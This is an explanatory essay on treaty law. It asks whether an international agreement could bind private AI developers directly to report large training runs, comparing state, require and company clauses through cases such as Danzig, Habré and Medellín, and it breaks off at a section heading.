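# Legal basis for treaty obligations that bind private AI developers directly

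## Treaties, national law and the three ways to word a reporting duty

A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that binds them under international law, whatever its title. Companies do not join treaties. When governments agree on something that companies must do, each government normally has its legislature turn the promise into rules for people and companies, known as implementing law.

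Most developers of the largest AI models are private companies, and governments may one day agree in a treaty that these companies must report their biggest training runs to an international registry. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A national law implementing the reporting duty could take years to pass, or the legislature could reject it. Whether the treaty could bind a developer without such a law depends largely on the country, how the drafters word the duty, and what "bind" means.

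### From signature to entry into force

The rules for making treaties sit in a treaty of their own, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Negotiators settle a text, at a large conference by a two-thirds vote unless they choose another rule, and representatives of the states sign it. Signature alone can bind a state if the negotiators want it to. Most modern treaties need a further step, ratification, as Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, explains in a guide written for the US Congress. Ratification is an act towards other states: the government exchanges a formal document with its partners, or deposits it with whoever keeps the treaty's records. What has to happen at home beforehand is a matter for each constitution. In the United States two-thirds of the Senate must consent, and then the President ratifies. (The Senate itself, despite the common phrase,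 ratifies nothing.)

American usage can mislead drafters. Lawyers in the United States tend to use "treaty" only for agreements that go to the Senate and "executive agreement" for binding agreements that the President makes without it, though both are treaties in international law.

After a state signs a treaty but before it ratifies, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires only that it not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join. A state becomes a party only when it has consented to the treaty and the treaty is in force for it. Article 24 leaves the date of entry into force to the treaty's own terms, which often require a minimum number of ratifications. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that stays out, so a treaty that China had not accepted could not bind a Chinese developer, however it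 was worded.

The one binding AI treaty open to countries worldwide shows how long the gap between signing a treaty and being bound by it can last. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States signed that day. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories by late October 2026 but only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May. According to the Council of Europe, the convention can enter into force no sooner than three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still needed. Two years after signing, the US government therefore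 owes at most the restraint required by Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not apply to acts that ended before it entered into force for the state concerned, unless the parties intend otherwise. A reporting duty would therefore not cover a training run that finished the week before. Runs already under way are harder to handle because it is too late to report them in advance, so a careful drafter would add a sentence addressing them. States that want the duty to apply sooner can agree under Article 25 to apply the treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

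### National law as an excuse

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform. The one narrow exception, in Article 46, is for a state whose consent plainly broke a fundamental national rule on who may conclude treaties, so it does not cover a state that simply lacks a statute on AI reporting.

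A court may reject legislative delay as an excuse for breaching a treaty. Belgium sued Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, for torture. The UN Convention against Torture had been in force for Senegal since June 1987. After a first complaint against Habré in 2000, Senegalese courts held in 2000 and 2001 that they had no jurisdiction, and the legislature did not pass a law giving it to them until 2007. In *Obligation de poursuivre ou d'extrader* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that the court decisions, the late law and a lack of money could not justify the breach. The Convention set no deadline for the duty to prosecute, but the Court found that the text implicitly required states to perform it within a reasonable time.

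The same judgment matters for states outside the Vienna Convention, because the Court found that Article 27 reflects customary international law, meaning practice that states follow consistently out of a sense of legal obligation. Of the three states in the worked example that follows, only China is a party to the Convention, having acceded in 1997. The United States signed in 1970 but never ratified, and France does not appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* list. American courts and the executive branch generally treat the Convention as a guide to custom, though Mulligan cites testimony that the Senate disagrees "in important respects". That disagreement seems unlikely to affect the rule on national law, which is older than the Convention. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, had already put the rule into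 a draft declaration on the rights and duties of states, according to the Commission's own commentary, reproduced by IHRDA.

Under Article 29, a treaty normally covers a party's entire territory. This applies to federal states too, so the United States could not use California law to excuse a gap in its reporting.

All of this protects the other parties to the treaty. France, for example, cannot cite French law to China as an excuse for breaching the treaty. But a developer in Paris can still ask a French court what basis its duty has in French law.

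### What "bind" can mean

Someone who claims that a treaty binds AI companies could be making any of these claims, or all of them:

1. The treaty places a duty on the company in international law.
2. National courts treat that duty as law.
3. Somebody can punish a breach.

Whether a treaty places a duty on companies, whether national courts apply that duty as law, and whether a breach carries a penalty are separate questions. A treaty might place a duty on companies that the courts of half its parties ignore. Courts might accept the duty as law but have no penalty to attach to it. Most commonly, a company faces heavy fines under a national statute but has no duty under international law, because the treaty behind the statute imposes duties only on states.

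International law is usually taken to place no duties directly on private parties. States are the primary bearers of international obligations, according to a University of Auckland comment on the International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025. That opinion dealt at length with harm that comes largely from private emitters, but according to Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), it did not create direct obligations for businesses and affirmed the duty of states to regulate them. There are exceptions. Mulligan notes that during the twentieth century, human rights law and international criminal law came to regulate the conduct of individuals in some circumstances.

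Whether national courts treat a treaty duty as law depends first on the constitution. In monist states, ratified treaties become part of national law without further legislation. In dualist states, courts cannot apply a treaty to a company until the legislature has passed a law implementing it. The Organization for the Study of Treaty Law counts France as predominantly monist. Under Article 55 of the French constitution, a ratified treaty prevails over statutes once the government has published it, provided the other party also applies it. But even a French court that accepts a treaty as law may find that it binds only governments and places no duty on companies.

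US law classifies each treaty provision as self-executing or non-self-executing. Courts can apply a self-executing provision as federal law without an act of Congress. A non-self-executing provision binds the country internationally but needs legislation before courts can apply it. Courts decide which kind a provision is mainly from the text and any conditions the Senate attached to its consent. Specialists disagree about the domestic legal status of non-self-executing provisions. Mulligan says they create no rights or obligations that US courts can enforce as domestic law. Vázquez (2008), in *Treaties as Law of the Land*, agrees that courts cannot enforce them but calls "untenable" the common view that they lack the force of domestic law.

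In EU law, a provision has direct effect if a person can rely on it in court without further legislation. The Court of Justice of the European Union looks, roughly, for an obligation that is clear, precise and complete without further measures. For a duty on AI developers, horizontal direct effect matters most, because it lets a provision be enforced against a private person or company and not only against a public authority. These terms matter for a developer in Paris because the EU can join treaties in its own right, as it did with the AI convention, and within the EU's powers, EU law then determines the treaty's effect in France. A regulation, unlike a treaty, is EU legislation and is directly applicable, which means it binds persons and companies in every member state without any national law.

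Punishing a developer takes more than a rule that courts accept. Vázquez points out that even for ordinary statutes, a court may have to ask whether the person invoking the rule has standing (the right to bring the claim), whether the remedy fits, and whether the provision is definite enough to apply. A fine also requires an authority with the power to find out about the training run and impose the penalty, and a text that sets the amount. A treaty could in principle include all of this, but a single sentence telling developers to report includes none of it.

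### One duty, three wordings

Suppose that the United States, France and China are all Parties to a treaty that sets up a body, the Registry, to receive reports of large training runs. One developer is based in California, one in Paris and one in Hangzhou. The Registry is to have a report 30 days before any training run above 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. The drafters could write the duty in any of these ways:

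- State clause: "Each Party shall report to the Registry any training run above 10^26 FLOP by a developer based in its territory, at least 30 days before the run begins."
- Require clause: "Each Party shall require developers based in its territory to report to the Registry any training run above 10^26 FLOP, at least 30 days before the run begins."
- Company clause: "A developer based in the territory of a Party shall report to the Registry any training run above 10^26 FLOP, at least 30 days before the run begins."

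Now one of the developers starts a run of twice that size and tells nobody.

| Wording | No implementing law | Implementing law in place |
|---|---|---|
| State clause | The state is in breach. The developer has broken no rule. | The state is still in breach. The developer has broken national law if that law makes it inform the government. |
| Require clause | The state is in breach, and was before the run began. The developer has broken no rule. | The developer has broken national law. The state is in breach only if it fails to act on the law. |
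| Company clause | The developer is in breach of the treaty, if a treaty can bind it. The state is probably not in breach. | The developer has broken national law and, on the same condition, the treaty. The state is probably not in breach. |

Under the state clause, a government must ensure that the Registry receives a report, which it can do only if it knows about the run. If the developer is the one in California, the US government might answer that no federal statute let it demand the information. Article 27 rules out that argument. Governments may worry that this is too strict and ask for a softer text, such as a duty on each Party to report runs "of which it is aware". That would be worse for the other Parties, since a government could then comply by not looking for runs.

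Under the require clause, a state's duty is to have a law requiring the report, rather than to provide the report itself. In a similar situation, a state may be responsible if it has not taken "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit what private actors emit, according to a passage in the climate opinion quoted by ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*. The University of Eastern Finland's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* explains that the wrongful act in such a case is the failure to regulate, not the emissions. Applied to the Registry, this reasoning would put France in breach for having no reporting law, even in a year when the Paris developer trained nothing large. France would not be in breach merely because the developer ignored a law that France had passed and was enforcing.

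The weak point of the require clause as written is that it sets no deadline for passing the law. Based on the Habré judgment, a court would probably allow a reasonable time, but AI changes from month to month, so a fixed date would be better. A government might also pass a law and then not enforce it. The Court told Senegal that adopting the necessary legislation was not sufficient, but that remark rested on a separate duty to investigate in the Torture Convention. A drafter who wants enforcement should write "shall require and shall enforce" rather than rely on a court to infer a duty to enforce.

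Only the company clause tries to place a duty on the developer in international law. It gives a court in Paris, and perhaps one in California, a sentence with the developer as its subject. Its drawback is that there may be no government to hold responsible when a developer fails to report. If the Hangzhou developer did not report, the United States and France could not take it to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes only between states. They could complain against China, but China could reply that the clause gave it nothing to do. They might answer that good faith under Article 26 obliges a Party to make the treaty work on its own territory, a respectable argument but a weak basis for a reporting system. If Chinese courts also declined to apply the clause, the developer would have broken an international duty, at least on paper, and nobody could be made to answer for it.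 The drafters can avoid this by putting the company clause and the require clause in the same article, so that at least one government can be asked to account for a developer's failure to report.

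## Whether a treaty may address companies, and how AI treaty texts do it

No rule of international law stops states from placing duties on private companies by treaty. Vázquez (2005), in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, sees no conceptual obstacle to such treaties, although he doubts that states should make many of them. It is harder to tell whether a treaty has created such a duty, because a sentence such as "a developer shall report" may place a duty on the developer or may only tell governments to make developers report. The leading authority on how to tell the difference is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1928 advisory opinion on the *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig*, which concerned railway officials' claims for money owed to them.

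### The Danzig railway officials

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles made Danzig, now Gdańsk, a free city and promised Poland control of the city's railways. In October 1921, Danzig and Poland signed an agreement on the officials who would move from the city's service to Poland's. Danzig later argued that these officials could sue the Polish railway administration in the Danzig courts for money due under the agreement. In April 1927, the League of Nations' High Commissioner in Danzig decided that the officials could sue on their contracts of service, but that the agreement was not part of those contracts. Danzig appealed to the League's Council, which asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, for an advisory opinion.

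Poland argued, as a developer's lawyer would today, that a treaty creates rights and obligations only between the governments that conclude it. It said that the agreement gave the officials no rights because Poland had not written it into Polish legislation, and that Poland would answer only to Danzig for any breach.

In *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig* (1928), the Permanent Court of International Justice concluded that a treaty can create rights and obligations for individuals directly if the parties intend it to. The Court accepted Poland's starting point that, under a well-established principle, an international agreement does not by itself give private people rights or duties. But it said the parties may intend to adopt "definite rules creating individual rights and obligations and enforceable by the national courts". The Court looked for that intention in the contents of the agreement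 and in how Danzig and Poland had applied it.

The judges concluded that the officials could sue, and found several signs that the agreement governed them directly. Some articles were specific enough to support a claim for money. Another allowed Poland to write its own disciplinary laws for the officials, but required an amendment to the agreement if those laws departed from it, which would have been unnecessary if Polish law alone governed the officials. Poland relied on an article that left all matters affecting the officials to the Polish railway administration, but the judges refused to read it as making the agreement depend on a Polish regulation. Both sides had also signed a memorandum on 1 December 1921, the day Poland took over the railways, in which they recognised that the agreement was taking full effect.

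This is good authority for a company clause, up to a point. The general statement covers obligations as well as rights, but in the case itself private people were claiming rights against a public railway, and nobody was trying to enforce the agreement against an official. Neither government disputed that the Danzig courts could hear claims on the officials' contracts of service, so the judges only had to decide whether the agreement was part of those contracts. A developer that fails to report has no contract with the Registry, and no court already has jurisdiction over the complaint.

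The opinion's wording also leaves some room for doubt. A cautious reader could take "the adoption by the Parties" of rules for individuals to mean that the two governments promised each other to put such rules into force at home. That reading fits the outcome badly, since the officials won even though no Polish law repeated the agreement.

### Wording that only looks like a duty on a company

The Warsaw Convention of 1929, on international air travel, provides that "a carrier shall be liable" for harm to passengers in certain circumstances. In 2004 the US Supreme Court described this as imposing liability on the airline. Vázquez considers that description inexact. He argues that the convention obliges states to apply its liability rules when passengers sue, so only a state can breach it. A British airline owes damages because Parliament passed legislation applying the rules, and an American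 airline owes them because the US Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land.

Other treaties avoid the ambiguity with require clauses, which name the state as the party with the duty. The 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, one of Vázquez's examples, covers bribery by companies but requires states to make it a crime. The UN convention on racial discrimination likewise requires states to prohibit and end discrimination by "any persons, group, or organization."

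The company clause in the worked example is phrased in the same way as the Warsaw Convention. A court that followed Vázquez's reading would treat it as an instruction to the United States, France and China to recognise the duty in their own law. The Hangzhou developer would then owe nothing under international law, but China could no longer claim that the clause required nothing of it. A loosely worded company clause might therefore have the same effect as a require clause. Drafters should not rely on this, because the Parties would not know which kind of clause they had until someone litigated it.

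According to Vázquez, an express statement that a duty applies directly to private entities would settle whether the treaty binds companies directly. He also accepts a less obvious sign, a provision that exposes companies to international enforcement, even by a body that does not exist yet. He relies on the general ban on retroactive punishment. A tribunal set up in 2032, for example, could penalise a developer for a 2029 training run only if the duty already bound the developer in 2029. States that provide for such a future tribunal in their treaty therefore imply that the duty binds companies from the start.

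Whether a treaty binds a company directly or only through national law matters greatly to the company's directors, who must pursue the shareholders' interests within the law. If the treaty reaches the company only through national law, the directors formally need to consider only national law, and a California developer could ignore the reporting duty until Congress or a US court gave it effect. Vázquez notes that if the treaty binds the company itself, the company risks action by an international institution, including one that states create later.

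### How rarely states have done it

International law places a few duties on private individuals, chiefly the prohibitions of war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour, but even these have mostly not been extended to companies. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunals tried managers of IG Farben, Flick and Krupp, but could not try the companies because they had jurisdiction only over individuals.

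In his 2013 book *Corporate Obligations under International Law*, Markos Karavias examined state practice and found states very reluctant to bind companies directly. Ryngaert (2016), in a review of the book, agrees with Karavias that companies have no obligations under international human rights law or international criminal law, whether from treaties or from custom. The exceptions Karavias identified are contracts that companies sign with international institutions, such as exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority. The Danzig officials also signed declarations accepting the conditions in the agreement, although the judges saw no need to decide the declarations' legal effect.

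A few investment treaties now go beyond what Karavias found. One that Morocco and Nigeria signed in 2016 requires foreign investors themselves to uphold human rights in the host state. Such clauses confirm that states can address companies directly, but they cover only investors who are claiming the protection of the same treaty. A reporting duty alone offers AI developers no comparable benefit.

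Some scholars debate whether a company is a "subject" of international law, roughly an entity that the law treats as a person and that can bring at least some international claims. Companies partly fit that description, since they bring claims against governments in investment arbitration and can be targets of UN Security Council sanctions. Alvarez (2011), in *Are Corporations "Subjects" of International Law?*, calls the question at best a distraction. He argues that drawing legal conclusions from a company's status tends to have unintended consequences, and warns people who want to hold companies to account that calling them subjects may hurt that cause. His example is *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the US Supreme Court protected political spending by companies as free speech.

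Drafters can follow that advice and still keep the company clause. The Danzig judges started from what Poland and the city had agreed, not from what sort of legal person a railway official was. A treaty can likewise give developers one precise duty and state that it gives them no rights, which leaves the larger argument about personhood unresolved.

Companies already have some rights, however, and Karavias thinks this complicates any duty placed on them. Unlike a government, a company can invoke its own human rights against those of citizens, in particular the right to property, so somebody has to balance the two. A developer in Paris might say that a report revealing its plans to competitors takes away the value of its trade secrets. Ryngaert doubts, rightly it seems, that the source of the duty makes much difference here, since companies can already set their rights against duties in national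 law. The practical answer is to limit what the report contains and who may read it, whichever of the three wordings the drafters choose.

### Oil companies and the 1992 Fund Convention

The best working model of a treaty clause that addresses companies is Article 10 of the 1992 Fund Convention, which covers oil spills. When a tanker pollutes a coast, the shipowner and its insurer normally pay compensation up to a limit. Beyond that limit, an international fund pays under the convention, up to a higher ceiling. Companies finance the fund through Article 10, which requires contributions from any person who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude oil or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year at ports or terminals in a member state.

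Each year, every member state sends the fund's Director a list of the companies above the threshold and the quantities they received. The member states, meeting as the fund's Assembly, decide how much money to raise. The Director calculates each company's share from its tonnage and invoices the company, which pays the fund directly.

If a company does not pay, interest accrues and the Director has to pursue the debt. Article 2 requires each member state to recognise the fund as a legal person that can sue in its national courts, and no international court hears the claim. Article 13 requires the state to ensure that companies meet their obligation to contribute, imposing sanctions if it thinks them necessary.

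| Duty under the Fund Convention | Who owes it | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the contribution | The company that received the oil, unless its government has chosen to pay instead | Interest, then a claim by the fund in a national court |
| Tell the fund who received oil, and how much | The state | The state must compensate the fund for any resulting loss |
| Ensure that companies pay | The state | The state is in breach of the convention |

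The text is strong evidence that the drafters meant the company to owe the money under the treaty. Article 13 refers to an obligation to contribute "arising under this Convention". Article 14 allows a government to declare that it takes over the obligations that would otherwise fall on companies in its territory, which makes little sense unless the companies have obligations to take over. A court that applied the Danzig approach would find more evidence of this intent here than in the Warsaw Convention.

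States still enforce this duty through national law. In the United Kingdom, a dualist state, the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 repeats the duty to contribute and lets the government demand information from oil importers. A British refinery that ignored its invoice would lose its case under that Act. France is a member of the fund. China has accepted the 1992 convention only for Hong Kong, and the United States has not joined and runs its own national fund. Two of the three states in the worked example have therefore not accepted even this well-tried version of a company clause for their main territory.

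The most important point for drafters of AI rules is that the convention requires governments to file the reports, even though companies owe the money. This is probably because the fund can detect an unpaid invoice by comparing what it billed with what it received, but when a report is missing, it cannot tell whether a company hid its imports or had none. The Registry would have the same difficulty with a developer that trains a model without disclosing it. Making governments responsible for the reports does not remove the difficulty, and some members of the oil fund have filed theirs late or not at all. But it does give the fund somebody to complain to, and a state whose failure to report causes a loss must compensate the fund.

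### The UN drafts on business and human rights

At the United Nations, two attempts to write duties for companies have ended with the duties on states or with no treaty. In August 2003, a UN expert body approved *Norms* on the human rights responsibilities of companies. The document was worded as a company clause ("transnational corporations shall") and provided for monitoring by UN bodies and by mechanisms "yet to be created". Vázquez treats the monitoring article as a strong sign that the drafters wanted the duties to apply directly. Business groups complained that the *Norms* would shift responsibility for human rights from governments to companies, and the UN Commission on Human Rights shelved them in April 2004. John Ruggie, whom the UN then appointed to work on the subject, called them a non-starter, according to Alvarez. He based companies' human rights responsibilities on social expectations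 rather than law.

Negotiations on a binding treaty began after 2014, when the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group at the initiative of Ecuador and other states. In 2017 the group's chair circulated a paper on what the treaty might contain, including obligations for companies themselves. The first full draft, in July 2018, left those obligations out. It instead required states to pass laws making companies check for and prevent human rights abuses in their operations. The revised drafts of 2019, 2020 and 2021 and the updated draft of July 2023 took the same approach. Under the 2023 text, states must regulate businesses in their territory or under their control, and must require them by law to carry out these checks. The drafts address companies' own responsibility mainly in the preamble, which imposes no duty.

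The company clause lasted less than a year in the treaty negotiations before the require clause replaced it. How bad a sign this is for an AI reporting duty depends on why states dropped the company clause. One weakness of the *Norms* was their vagueness, since they would have had companies contribute to rights such as adequate housing and the highest attainable standard of health. States owe those rights only gradually and as far as their resources allow, and Vázquez asks what that could mean for a company, for instance whether it must pay the highest wages it can afford. That objection mostly doesn't apply to the reporting duty, which has a threshold, a deadline and an addressee. But governments would still be reluctant to let an international text impose duties directly on their companies, and the AI texts written so far reflect that reluctance.

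### What the AI texts say

The most complete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until that can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from an international authority, the Coalition Technical Body, and from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

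Under Article IV(2) of the draft, "Each Party shall report any training run above the Monitored Threshold" of 10^22 FLOP before the run starts. The next sentence extends this duty to runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". This is a state clause, and its threshold is ten thousand times lower than the one in the worked example. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week. A government would therefore have to learn about runs by small firms and university laboratories as well as those by a few famous developers.

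The report must also include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. A government does not have a private developer's code and data, and could report them only if national law let it demand them. The state clause therefore depends on a national reporting law that the article never mentions. Scher and colleagues evidently expect such laws. They cite two precedents for controlling private industry, the US statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

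Their draft also imposes an unconditional duty to report every run above 10^22 FLOP, which avoids the loophole of covering only runs that a government knows about. A separate paragraph requires a Party that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it.

The draft comes close to addressing companies in two places. One is Article VII, which lists ways of verifying how chips are used, including a declaration by the operator of a large group of chips about the work it runs on them. The operator would then give information to an international body. But in the sentence introducing the list, it is the Parties who "accept" verification, and the declaration is only one method that the Technical Body may choose. An operator that refused to make a declaration would not breach any duty of its own under that article.

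The more serious legal gap is in Article IV, which lets the Technical Body order a pause in a training run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities in the model, but does not say who must obey. If the developer must, an international body would be giving orders directly to a private company, which is a bigger step than any reporting duty. If only the government must, it needs a national law already in place that lets it stop a run at once, because a law passed after the order would come too late. Either approach is defensible, but the text should specify which one applies.

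Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more conventional arrangement. Companies would notify their own governments before the largest training runs, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise the national systems and check that they work. In a treaty, this would be a require clause backed by inspectors. Neither Belfield's plan nor the reporting article by Scher and colleagues uses a company clause.

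### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only one of these texts that governments have signed, and it gives states the most discretion over companies. As the American Society of International Law (ASIL) explains in a short comment, it applies mainly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, and lets each state decide how to treat other private actors. Under Article 3(1)(b), each party must still address risks from private actors' AI activities in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It must also declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main chapters to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

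The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces the declarations made so far. When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared that it "shall apply the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors. Ukraine chose the alternative in May 2025 and promised other appropriate measures, without naming any. The EU declared that it would apply the chapters through its AI Act.

Neither Norway nor Ukraine has bound its companies directly, although Norway's wording may suggest that it has. The subject of Norway's sentence is the Kingdom of Norway, and the chapters it promises to apply are also written for states. They typically require each party to adopt or maintain measures of some kind, so they contain no instruction that a developer in Oslo could follow. That developer would have to wait for Norwegian law, just as a developer in Kyiv would have to wait for Ukrainian law. Norway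 has, however, given up some freedom over the content of its law.

The choice in Article 3(1)(b) is also evidence of what the governments intended. The convention cannot plausibly bind private actors by its own force when each government can decide how to cover them and can amend its declaration later. On the Danzig approach, this would defeat any attempt to enforce the convention directly against a developer.

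As of 23 October 2026, the convention was not in force, and only the EU had ratified it. The Treaty Database showed no declarations from the other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, so none of those four had recorded how it would treat private developers. China had not signed the convention.

Such flexibility may be worth accepting in a convention about human rights and democracy to get wide membership. But it would ruin a registry, because reports are useful only if they cover the same runs in the same way. A state free to choose "other appropriate measures" could choose a voluntary code that its largest developer ignores.

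### Whether a company clause is worth having

The legal case for a clause that clearly binds developers is that their duty begins the day the treaty enters into force for their country, even if the legislature takes five years to act. A court that can apply treaties then has a definite rule to apply. If states later create a tribunal, it can also rule on developers' breaches from those five years, which it could not do if the treaty had bound only governments.

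Vázquez thinks governments would resist treaty duties that bind companies directly, and explains why with a dilemma about enforcement. In theory, governments should find such duties harmless. States alone decide which private actors international law will recognise, as Ryngaert points out, and duties on companies may protect the wider interests of society.

Usually only the state answers for a breach of a treaty, so the state decides whether its companies comply. It can pass a law, or decline to and take the consequences. If an international body could punish companies effectively, the government would lose that choice. Vázquez compares this change to the founding of the United States as a nation. Under the Articles of Confederation, the central government could address only the states, which often disobeyed, and the Constitution let it make law for individuals. He adds that states sometimes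 have reason to break a rule, because international law develops partly through breaches that other states come to accept.

With a reporting duty, governments' loss of control would matter most for secret work. If the California developer trains a model for American intelligence agencies, the US government may want to keep the training run secret from other countries. Under a require clause, the government can exempt the run and answer to France and China for doing so. Under an enforced company clause, the developer has to disobey either its own government or the treaty. Governments would foresee this and would probably insist on a national security exception, which could easily become the largest gap in the system.

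Vázquez expects many companies to ignore a treaty duty if nobody can punish them for breaking it. He argues that states often keep treaties without being forced to because they agreed to the rule, because other states can retaliate, and because a reputation for breaking promises makes the next treaty harder to get. Companies did not agree to the rule, and reputation restrains them less because they belong to a society of thousands or millions, compared with 191 states.

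Part of this argument is weaker for AI developers. Belfield estimates that governing the most advanced AI can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. In a group that small, each company has a reputation to protect, and if the press and rival firms learned of an unreported training run, they would take an interest. But retaliation works no better against AI developers than against other companies. The obvious way for a rival to retaliate would be to stop reporting too, which would leave the Registry without reports from either developer.

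Ryngaert concludes from similar considerations that duties placed directly on companies may have mostly symbolic value, and that reformers would do better to rely on enforcement by states and markets. That is persuasive against a company clause standing alone. It has less force against one that enlists the state as well, as the Fund Convention does. An article for the Registry on the same pattern might read:

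1. A developer based in the territory of a Party shall report to the Registry any training run above 10^26 FLOP, at least 30 days before the run begins.
2. Paragraph 1 binds developers directly from the day this treaty enters into force for that Party, whether or not the Party has adopted implementing law.
3. Each Party shall ensure that developers based in its territory comply with paragraph 1, and shall have penalties for non-compliance in force within twelve months.
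4. Each Party shall send the Registry, every year, the name of each developer based in its territory that has enough computing capacity to carry out such a run.

Paragraph 1 is the company clause unchanged. Paragraph 2 removes the doubt that surrounds the Warsaw Convention. In paragraph 3, "ensure" places a heavier duty on governments than "require" would, since a Party whose developer hides a run would be in breach even if it had passed a good law. Some governments may accept only a promise to legislate and enforce. Paragraph 4 is based on the oil fund's lists and lets the Registry follow up when a company is listed year after year but never reports a run.

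Paragraph 2 is the one negotiators are most likely to strike out. Without it, the article still works about as well as the Fund Convention, with national law enforcing it. But in the months or years before a national law exists, a developer could argue that paragraph 1 was addressed only to its government, and a tribunal created later might have to agree.

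## Testing whether a reporting clause is self-executing in the United States

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes "all Treaties" part of "the supreme Law of the Land" alongside federal statutes, and judges in every state must follow them. A treaty clause could therefore bind developers directly, but the Supreme Court has held since 1829 that some treaty provisions need an act of Congress before courts can apply them. Such provisions are now the norm in practice. Nearly every multilateral treaty that the United States has joined since the 1980s relies on legislation, either passed for the purpose or already on the books.

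A drafter can test a reporting clause in this order:

1. Read the text. Does it lay down a rule now, and for whom, or does it promise that the government will act later?
2. Read the Senate's resolution of consent, which may declare that the treaty is not self-executing.
3. Ask whether the Constitution reserves the matter to legislation, as it does with spending.
4. Ask separately whether anyone has a right to sue.

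### Reading the text

The first step comes from two disputes over land that Spain had once governed. Spain ceded Florida to the United States in an 1819 treaty, whose English text said that Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to the people in possession. In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), two men claimed a tract in Louisiana under such a grant. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a treaty is equivalent to a statute when it "operates of itself". But he read the land-grant clause as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants later. Congress had not confirmed this one, so the claimants lost.

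Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the Court also looked at the Spanish text, where the verb meant that the treaty itself confirmed the grants. Marshall now concluded that the same article needed no legislation, and the landowner won. A treaty between the United States, France and China would probably have official texts in several languages, so its drafters should check that "shall report" is an immediate command in all of them.

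The leading modern case began with a murder. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for killing two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The police never told him that he could ask for help from the Mexican consulate, as a treaty on consular relations requires. Mexico sued, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, including his. Medellín asked American courts to apply that judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), agreed that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but held that Texas courts did not have to follow it without an act of Congress. (Nor could a memorandum from President George W. Bush fill the gap.)

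The decision in Medellín v. Texas depended heavily on Article 94 of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, read this as a commitment to future action by the political branches, noting that the article did not use "shall" or "must". The article's only remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority took this diplomatic remedy as a sign that courts were not meant to enforce the judgments. The executive branch had also consistently taken that view, and Medellín could not name one country whose courts treated such judgments as binding.

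Roberts denied that a treaty needs "talismanic words" to be self-executing. He cited commercial treaties that the Court had applied because of their language. In one of those cases, *Kolovrat v. Oregon* (1961), an 1881 treaty with Serbia allowed people in Yugoslavia to inherit property that Oregon law would have denied them. According to the majority, a President who wants a treaty to have domestic effect can ensure that the text plainly provides for it and then ask the Senate to consent on those terms.

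The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarised the doctrine in section 310 of its *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, adopted in 2018. Courts often follow Restatements but do not have to. Under section 310, a judge asks whether the President and the Senate understood the provision to be directly enforceable in court. The judge considers how precise and obligatory the provision is, and whether it takes effect at once or calls for further measures. Schaefer (2024), in *Self-Executing International Agreements and Private Rights of Action*, considers the Restatement a significant advance but would have courts also consider whether the agreement has its own international enforcement mechanism and whether other countries give the provision direct effect. Both factors could count against treating the Registry's reporting clause as self-executing,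 because its treaty might well refer missing reports to a council of governments, and Chinese courts might decline to apply the duty.

A self-executing provision does not necessarily bind companies. "Each Party shall report" is precise and mandatory, but a court could apply it directly and still find that only the government has an obligation, because the subject of the sentence is "Each Party."

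### The Senate's declaration

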